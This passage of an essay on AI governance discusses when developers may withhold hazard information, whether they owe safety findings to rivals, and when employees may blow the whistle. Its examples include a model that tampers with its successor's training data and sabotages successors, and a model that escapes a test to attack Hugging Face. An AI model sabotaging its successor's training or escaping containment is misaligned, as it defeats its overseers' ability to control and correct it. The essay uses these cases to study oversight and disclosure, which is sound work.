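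The developer therefore has good reason to withhold the commands from the public, and perhaps the approach. It has much less reason to hide that its model can attack critical infrastructure, since attackers already know that waterworks use computers. Bommasani and colleagues thought companies could safely publish general facts about a risk, especially one already shown in other models.

Bostrom's list of information hazards also includes the intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival will obtain a firm's secrets. This endangers the firm, not the public, so a company that withholds something as "an information hazard" should specify which kind it means.

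Secrecy can also draw attention to what is hidden. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Similarly, if a company blacks out one page of a biology report, an attacker may decide to focus on finding out what that page says.

Public safety justifies less secrecy about loss-of-control risks than about weapons risks. A terrorist gains almost nothing from learning that a model tampered with its successor's training data in 6 of 200 trials. The company would need to keep secret only the exact details of the monitoring that caught the model.

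### Bird flu and software flaws

In 2011, biologists had to decide what to withhold. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The advisers proposed sharing those details privately with scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them.

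Nobody managed to set up a system for this. It was unclear who would qualify, who would decide, and how so many recipients would keep the secret. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favored publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because people monitoring wild viruses needed to know which mutations to look for. The American advisers reviewed revised versions in March and voted to support publishing them, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* had published them by the end of June.

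The original recommendation, a form of tiered disclosure, failed largely because the private tier didn't exist. AI companies are better placed to use tiered disclosure because they already share some confidential material with government institutes and outside testers.

Security researchers have a better system, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The deadline matters because some makers used to ignore private reports. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week, naming the product and the deadline but leaving out technical details that would show how to use the flaw.

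A software flaw may need to stay secret only until users install a fix, but a recipe for a virus may stay dangerous for decades because nobody can quickly fix people's vulnerability to it. AI has hazards of both kinds. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can block a trick that defeats the model's safeguards and then publish it. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, and the trick may remain useful to attackers for as long as people use the model. The same trick may also work on other companies' models, so one developer's fix doesn't always make it safe to publish the trick.

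### The model Anthropic wouldn't sell

Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tech Brew's *Mythos continues to mystify* (2026) describes how the model could find decades-old flaws in software, combine several of them and write working attacks by itself. Anthropic gave access to a coalition of companies, Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first model card for a model it wasn't making commercially available.

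Skeptics had heard a similar argument in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it wrote convincing fake news, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Some researchers thought this wise and others thought it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The Decoder considered Anthropic's case much better supported because of the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

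A better objection is that Anthropic chose who benefited. Glasswing's members included some of the world's largest technology companies, while a small firm outside the coalition had to hope that its suppliers were members. Some selection was unavoidable, because giving the model to everyone would have given it to attackers too, but an independent body could have reviewed Anthropic's choices.

The secrecy also had no end date. Anthropic announced no plan for a commercial release. Tech Brew reported a warning that rivals might have similar models within months, so withholding the model might give defenders only that much time. The public had no schedule for learning whether defenders had used it well.

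Anthropic did worse when it later released Mythos 5 and a public version with safeguards, Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic had restricted performance on AI research without telling users. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the system so that it refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user either way.

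Anthropic may have had a good safety reason for the original limit, but it should not have kept the limit secret. An outside researcher measuring how well the model could do AI research would have got a falsely low result and might have published it.

央广网 suggested that companies would regain more trust by showing how they assess risks and what could restrain them than by issuing more warnings. If the staff debate Mills reported ends with companies keeping their strongest models permanently in-house, they will withhold models far more often and will need rules for doing so.

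### How to keep a secret honestly

The philosopher Sissela Bok, in *Secrets* (1983), argued that secrecy is neither good nor bad in itself. She didn't presume it was wrong, as she presumed lying was, because people need some secrecy to make plans and protect themselves. But she thought secrecy should be presumed wrong when the people keeping secrets have power over others, because it weakens a check on how they use that power. She also warned that secrecy harms the judgment of the people who keep it, since outsiders can't correct mistakes they don't know about.

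On Bok's view, a frontier developer that withholds knowledge of a catastrophic risk has to justify itself. It can do so fairly if it admits that it is withholding something, explains why, gives the information to someone able to check it, and sets a date for reviewing the decision. Suppose a developer discovers a short sequence of requests that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. It could publish this notice:

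> On 3 June we found a way to make our current model give dangerous biological help. We are withholding the method because it still works. The UK's AI Security Institute has had the full details since 4 June. We will report again by 3 September, whether or not we have fixed the problem.

Attackers learn very little from the notice, since people already try to defeat safeguards. But voters, customers and journalists learn that the safeguards failed and when to ask about it again. The reason given for secrecy is specific enough to be proved wrong, and the institute could test it by trying the method.

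Whoever reviews a company's decision to keep a hazard secret needs expertise and independence. A regulator with no biologists can't judge whether a biological method is dangerous, and a consultant who depends on the company for work may be reluctant to disagree with it. The reviewer should also be free to say publicly that they disagree with the secrecy, even if they can't reveal the secret.

Chemical law offers a model for the review date. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, many confidentiality claims lapse after ten years unless the company shows that it still needs them. The first of these claims began to expire on 22 June 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). Ten years is far too long for most AI secrets, since the basic design behind today's language models dates only from 2017. Ninety days is a better starting point for a flaw that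 the company can fix. A virus design might stay secret indefinitely, but the company should still have to justify that at each review.

Occasionally even the notice would be dangerous. If no one suspected that a certain kind of attack was possible, announcing a secret about it could prompt people to look for it. In her earlier book *Lying* (1978), Bok argued that a democracy could accept a deceptive practice, such as unmarked police cars, if people could debate it openly in advance, even though drivers don't know which cars are the police's. A developer could similarly publish a rule that it may delay a notice for up to 90 days if an outside checker agrees. The public would then know that such delays happen, but not when.

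### Does this invite abuse?

Companies could treat all these conditions as a formality. A company can easily label information "withheld for public safety" and renew the secrecy every 90 days indefinitely. It might find a checker who rarely objects, and it could even use the label as advertising. Critics might reasonably prefer a simple rule that companies must publish everything they know about a hazard.

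Governments have abused secrecy in ways that support the critics. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians who died sued and requested the accident report. The Air Force refused, citing national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it showed that the Air Force had not made changes to the plane meant to prevent engine fires, and it contained no technical account of the secret equipment.

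The *Reynolds* case is a strong reason not to trust whoever keeps the secret, but a weaker reason to reject the conditions for secrecy, because the Court skipped the most important one, independent review. A judge who had read the report in private could have given the widows the pages about maintenance and withheld any that described the equipment.

A rule requiring companies to publish everything would also fail in the cases where it mattered most. The developer in the example would have to publish working instructions for getting a virus recipe from its model, and few people would support the rule after seeing it applied once. Companies would then get an exception, probably a vague one like SB 53's, so it is better to write the exception carefully from the start.

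Several changes would make abuse harder. A regulator could choose the checker, or companies could draw one from an approved list. The law could fine companies for frivolous secrecy claims, as it does with chemicals, and require a new explanation for each renewal. The regulator could also publish how many secrets each company holds and for how long, so that readers could distinguish a company with 3 secrets, all under six months old, from one with 140 that it has renewed for years.

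The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of each document it withholds. The fingerprint is a short code, computed from the document, that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. When the document came out, readers could confirm that the company had not rewritten it to look better.

None of this would stop a company from hiding a hazard from its checker as well. Outsiders would then learn of the hazard only if something went wrong or an employee told them.

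## Must a company share safety findings with its rivals?

A company that has good reason to keep a hazard from the public may still owe a warning to its competitors, who build their models similarly and may have the same flaw. The findings that matter most are safety-critical ones, which another developer could use to avoid a catastrophe. One might be a new failure in training, such as a model that learns to tamper with its successor's data. Another might be a misuse method, such as a series of requests that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus. A third might be a safeguard, such as a monitor that reliably catches the tampering.

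When a company tells its rivals about a failure or a misuse method it has found, the main drawback for the company is some embarrassment. Companies have more reason to keep a good safeguard to themselves, because it can cost millions to develop and can attract customers.

### Five companies and one fix

The main argument for sharing is that a catastrophe at any company harms everyone. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6%. One company then finds a fix that halves its own risk. If it keeps the fix to itself, the chance of at least one disaster falls to 1 − (0.98<sup>4</sup> × 0.99), or about 8.7%. If all five adopt it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.9%. About four-fifths of that reduction comes from the rivals using the fix.

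The finder may still prefer to say nothing. Suppose it is worth $100 billion, would lose all of that in a disaster at any of the five companies, and expects to earn an extra $5 billion by being the only one with the fix. Sharing the fix would lower the risk of disaster by 3.8 percentage points, which is worth $3.8 billion to the finder's shareholders. They are therefore $1.2 billion better off if it keeps quiet. If a disaster would kill a million people, keeping quiet adds about 38,000 expected deaths.

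Real risks would be correlated across developers. A flaw at one is probably present at others, which makes a warning more valuable. But if all five developers rely on the same fix and it has a hidden defect, they could all fail together, so the company that found the flaw should also share its evidence that the fix works.

### What the companies share now

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit launched in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy and skill with biological weapons.

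The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. It did not say how many findings members had shared or how quickly. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online commenter noted that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how it is enforced. The commenter also thought that company lawyers might let rivals see research that they wouldn't let the company publish, because the risk of bad publicity would be lower.

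The break-ins of 2026 suggest the private channel has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the agreement more than a year earlier, yet Anthropic's review came after OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI warned Anthropic privately before then, the warning had no visible effect.

Companies can also look for failures in each other's models. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Both companies published their findings. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often than OpenAI's o3 did, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

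This kind of test is valuable because a rival has no reason to overlook embarrassing results. As the lawyer Felstead (2025) pointed out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, its main weakness was that the companies tested only models they had already released. Any danger they found would already have reached the public.

In 2026 developers began calling for shared standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body in July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in early September that industry practices could prevent a "race to the bottom" if they developed alongside government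 oversight.

Later that month the plan no longer included the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch their own body by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* said the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set one up just to respond to public worry.

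### Nuclear plants

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers. The company still had not warned them by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at another of its reactors, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

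That December, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It collects failure reports from every plant and tells the others what to change. Its teams inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and the chief executives learn how their plants compare.

Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident could close them all. They also had a financial stake in each other's safety. Federal law makes every operator contribute if an accident's costs exceed the insurance of the plant at fault, and the industry's insurer considered the institute's grades when it set premiums. The institute also had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down. The institute had criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success before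 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987, after learning that control-room staff were sleeping on duty.

AI companies would find this harder to copy. Most electric utilities had regional monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. The AI companies' planned body would also lack a regulator that could act when a member ignored it. The institute also keeps its grades from the public, so a similar body for AI could keep rivals informed without informing anyone else.

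### Near misses in the air

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, cited airlines as a precedent for working with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Airlines learned to share safety information partly because they had once failed to. In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

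The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited confidential reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, took over collecting the reports. It removes the names, looks for hazards and publishes what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Pilots and others have since sent in more than two million reports.

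AI companies could likewise report their near misses to a neutral body that has no power to fine them. But anonymity would protect them less than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which one a report described. The FAA's promise to pilots also covers only the FAA's own penalties, and an AI company would worry about lawsuits as well.

### Does antitrust law forbid it?

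Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

Felstead thought that most safety cooperation, including joint testing and sharing reports of incidents, would probably be legal. It would be riskier if the companies also exchanged prices or release dates. But he argued that uncertainty could deter them anyway, since even a lawsuit they won would be expensive.

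An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court might treat it as a restriction of output. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that safety might not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. But a company that publishes a warning on its own has made no agreement with anyone, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for withholding it.

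Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an antitrust exemption in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about defined AI risks if they did so in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. Companies receiving the information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The senators also sought to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

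The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk. The department would have to keep that notice from the public. That secrecy goes too far, since the department could tell voters about the delay without giving technical details.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One cited a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. But OpenAI's Lehane said the three companies needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, which does not fit that suspicion well.

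### Free riders

A company could also take its rivals' findings and contribute nothing. Suppose each of the five companies discovers a different fix, and each fix halves the remaining risk from any company that uses it. If they all share their fixes, the total risk falls to about 0.3%. If one company uses everyone's fixes but keeps its own secret, the total is still only about 0.6%. With the earlier figures, its secrecy earns its shareholders $5 billion and adds about $250 million to their expected losses.

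Punishing that company by no longer sharing with it would endanger everyone, because it would have only its own fix and the total risk would rise to about 1.5%. It would be better to give every developer warnings and essential fixes, and reserve other benefits, such as shared computing power or help with testing, for those that contribute. Insurers or regulators could also make membership a condition of doing business.

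### Findings that help rivals build stronger models

Some safety research also makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A company that shares such a method may speed up the AI race it is worried about.

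This objection is serious, but it doesn't always outweigh the benefit of sharing. In the example with one fix, sharing might also lead all five companies to build more dangerous models. The total risk would still be lower than if the finder had kept the fix, as long as each company's risk stayed below about 1.8%. When the effect on capability is larger, a developer could share the failure and a test for it but withhold the training method.

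### Careless and foreign rivals

A careless rival might use a new safeguard to justify moving faster, or leak a misuse method it received in confidence. But it may also need the safeguard most, because halving a 6% risk removes three percentage points, while halving a 2% risk removes only one. The company that found the method can reduce the danger of a leak by explaining how to block the misuse without describing every step of it.

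Foreign rivals raise a similar problem. Banks presented his bill as a way for American companies to defend themselves against China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). That is a reason not to send Chinese developers model weights or methods that would strengthen their models, but a weaker reason to withhold a warning that a common training method produces models that sabotage their successors. If four of the five companies in the first example adopted the fix and the fifth, a Chinese developer, did not, the total risk would be 5.9% instead of 4.9%, and Americans would face the added risk too.

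Governments have helped enemies with safety before. In the 1960s American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something like the electronic locks the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons. Partly for that reason, they described the locks publicly, which didn't require explaining how to build a better bomb.

### Justice or generosity?

People can demand what justice requires, but not generosity. When Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, it let other carmakers use the design for free. Most people would call that generous, since Volvo had paid for the work and its competitors had no obvious right to it.

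An AI company could say the same about a safeguard. But the people a disaster would kill have the strongest claim to it, not the rivals who would save money, and unlike car buyers, those people can't choose a safer company.

Warnings about failures and misuse methods are therefore a matter of justice, at least when sharing them is cheap and reasonably safe. Somebody should have warned TWA's pilots about the mountain, even though United did not owe TWA its flight schedules. Justice may require a company to give its rivals access to an expensive safeguard while still allowing it to charge them. In the first example, each of the four rivals could pay the finder $300 million to cover its $1.2 billion shortfall. If each rival is also worth $100 billion, the lower risk is worth far more to it than the fee. The finder should not withhold an urgent fix while the companies negotiate the price.

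A company's own statements can strengthen its duty to share safety findings. If it justifies building dangerous AI by saying it is more careful than its rivals, it weakens that defense by withholding findings that would make them more careful too. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead noted that the charter doesn't clearly define which projects would qualify or when, so it would be hard to hold OpenAI to the promise.

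The duty belongs to each company, but a shared institution would make it much easier to fulfill. It could protect confidential details, warn every developer at once and notice when several companies report the same failure. Companies that benefit from the race should help pay for the institution and accept its rules. A company that already knows of a serious danger must not wait for the institution, because it can contact the other developers directly. Even after telling the institution, a company should check that its rivals have received the warning. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his own company, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

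## May employees warn the public, and are they obliged to?

Suppose the company whose model tampered with its successor's training data decides to tell nobody. One of the two engineers who doubt the fix thinks there is a 5% chance that the successor will cause a catastrophe. She has told her manager, who listened but changed nothing. As far as she knows, the company is not breaking any law.

An employee who warned the public would be a whistleblower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* describes whistleblowers as insiders who bypass the usual chain of command and disclose non-public information to stop something illegal or immoral. Its example is Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator. The company's lawyers hounded him and his family, which cost the family hundreds of thousands of dollars. Shultz could point to a fraud, but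 an employee worried about catastrophic risk may not be able to.

### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George developed the standard theory of when to blow the whistle. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists his five conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The organization's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
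3. She has tried the other internal procedures, as far as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
5. She has sound reasons to think that a public warning would probably avert the harm without costing too much.

De George thought that the first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible and that all five make it a duty. The last two matter because whistleblowers often suffer badly, and morality doesn't usually require people to ruin themselves for a warning that nobody will believe.

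The engineer can satisfy the second and third conditions by going to the head of safety and then the board. But internal procedures can be slow. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) describes how Jeff Morris spent five years asking an Australian bank and its regulator to deal with harmful financial advice before he went to the media. An AI company could train several new models in that time. If the current model will be finished in six weeks, the engineer needn't wait for a three-month review.

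The first condition is harder to meet because it requires that the product *will* do serious harm, and she thinks it probably won't. Read literally, it would also stop an aircraft engineer from revealing that a plane had a 5% chance of crashing on its next flight. The condition makes sense only if it also covers serious risks of harm.

The logs would convince anyone that the model tampered with the data six times, but not that the retraining failed, since two of the engineer's colleagues have read them and think it worked. Novakovic's version of the fourth condition requires evidence of a "serious and likely danger", and 5% isn't likely. For catastrophic risk, a better test is whether an impartial observer who saw the evidence would want training to wait for an independent check. The engineer could probably pass that test, but an employee with only a general fear of AI could not.

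The employee would almost certainly fail De George's fifth condition for a duty to warn. Suppose the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would kill a billion people, and a public warning has a 2% chance of preventing it. The warning would save a million lives on average (5% × 2% × 1 billion), yet De George's theory would not require it. Under his theory, people would seldom have a duty to warn about the largest dangers, because one person can rarely stop them. But the calculation can't settle whether she has a duty either, since any frightened employee can choose numbers that make silence look indefensible.

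### Davis and complicity

*Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis 1996) argues that the standard theory doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. Davis tested his alternative on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 Boisjoly argued against launching *Challenger* in cold weather, but managers overruled him, and seven astronauts died. He then told a presidential commission what had happened. His testimony could not save the crew, so a theory that bases the duty to speak on preventing harm has trouble explaining why he was obliged to testify. Davis argues that silence would have made Boisjoly complicit in his company's misleading account of the disaster.

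On Davis's theory, an employee must speak out if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that her company is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals what she knows. She has this duty even if she is unlikely to succeed. The theory fits the engineer's case quite well, because she helped with the retraining that the company now treats as proof of safety.

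The theory is hard to apply here because it is unclear what counts as a wrong. If the wrong is endangering the public, the engineer's duty depends on whether the successor is dangerous, which she can't know. Her duty is easier to establish if the wrong is secrecy. Her chief executive promised to publish any sign of a model working against its makers, and the company is breaking that promise even if the fix worked.

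Davis also limits whistleblowing to current insiders, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. This excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson after he left. It would also let the engineer escape her duty by resigning quietly, although the successor would be just as dangerous after she left.

*Whistleblowing* (Oxford University Press) mentions another view, that whistleblowing is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy. This view resembles the argument from informed consent, but it would justify too many disclosures, since almost any company secret would help somebody make a decision.

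Any sensible reading of these theories therefore permits the engineer to speak. It is less clear whether she is obliged to, but the argument for a duty is stronger than in most cases because she has specific evidence and worked on the disputed fix herself.

### The price of leaving OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, known as a non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The news site Vox exposed the practice that May, and OpenAI backed down.

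Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. The threat put the most pressure on long-serving staff, who had the most shares and probably knew the most. It could also mislead outsiders, who would naturally assume that former employees had no criticisms if they didn't know that many had promised not to criticize the company.

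On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies won't use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with people's shares.
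- They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- They will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- They won't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but thought staff should be free to go to the public until then. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe takes a similar position on whistleblowing generally. It would protect people who go to the media when internal channels don't exist or can't reasonably be expected to work, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their information, even if it turns out to be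 wrong.

It can be hard to tell when a process has failed. If the board studies the engineer's complaint and rejects it, the board will think the process worked, but she may think it failed. The independent organization would be useful here because it could tell them who was right about the complaint.

### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but criticized both companies. He wrote in his statement that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but were locked in a race (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher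 resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in overseeing its models. He offered a prediction and an account of what his colleagues believed, and had no hidden test result to reveal, so he would struggle to meet De George's condition about evidence. But those conditions are mainly for people who disclose a company's secrets, and nobody needs to meet them to resign and give an honest opinion.

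Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported Coxon under their own names while still leading safety work at Anthropic. Marks said he was speaking only for himself. Their support gave the warning much more weight than Coxon, a researcher with four months' service, could have given it alone. It also suggests they felt freer to speak than the four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously in 2024.

Coxon could not have known how many people would see his post. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with similar statements by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's got 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thought this was partly because the public had since turned against data centers. If an employee's duty to warn depends on the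 likely result, it may therefore depend on what else is in the news at the time.

A large audience isn't evidence that a warning is true. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is right. Attention doesn't guarantee action either. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent measures, but the House's leaders showed little urgency. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

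David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI was more specific. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, a method that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as its systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson, because a company can improve after each failure and still depend on further failures to keep improving.

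Davis's theory fits Robinson better than Coxon. The public relies on safety reports to decide whether to trust a company. If Robinson thought OpenAI was being careless, his work on those reports could have helped hide that carelessness.

### Leave or stay?

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio wrote a public letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admitted that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time, because he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved. An employee whose salary, friendships and shares all depend on keeping her job has even more reason to distrust her own arguments for staying.

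There is still a good case for staying. If everyone who worries about safety leaves, people who worry less will run the tests and write the risk reports. Hubinger's and Marks's statements also carried weight partly because they still worked at Anthropic. The case is strongest for someone who looks for faults in a company's monitoring and can get them fixed, and weak for someone who mainly makes the models more powerful.

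An employee can guard against self-deception by writing down what would make her leave and giving the list to a friend outside the company. If the list includes the company releasing a model over the safety team's objections, and that happens, she will find it harder to invent a reason to stay.

Some people can leave a company and continue doing safety work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He could say that more comfortably from outside the company. But METR sees only what companies agree to show it, so it can't replace everyone who works inside them.

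### When the danger is legal

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees who report corporate fraud. These laws have the advantage that a court can compare what the employee reported with what the law forbids. But an engineer who is fired for reporting her fears about catastrophic risk won't be able to name a law she thought the company was breaking.

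Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might break out of a test and attack Hugging Face, and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. New York protects private employees who report such dangers, but most states protect only those who report legal violations.

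Whistleblower laws that cover only reports of illegal conduct might not protect an employee who reports a broken safety promise. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any law. California's SB 53 has since partly fixed this by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers that don't involve a violation of the law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting. Large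 developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

But SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The engineer probably qualifies because she worked on the fix. Coxon, who researched how to train models, might not have qualified. Neither could rely on SB 53 to protect a public post, since the public isn't among the permitted recipients.

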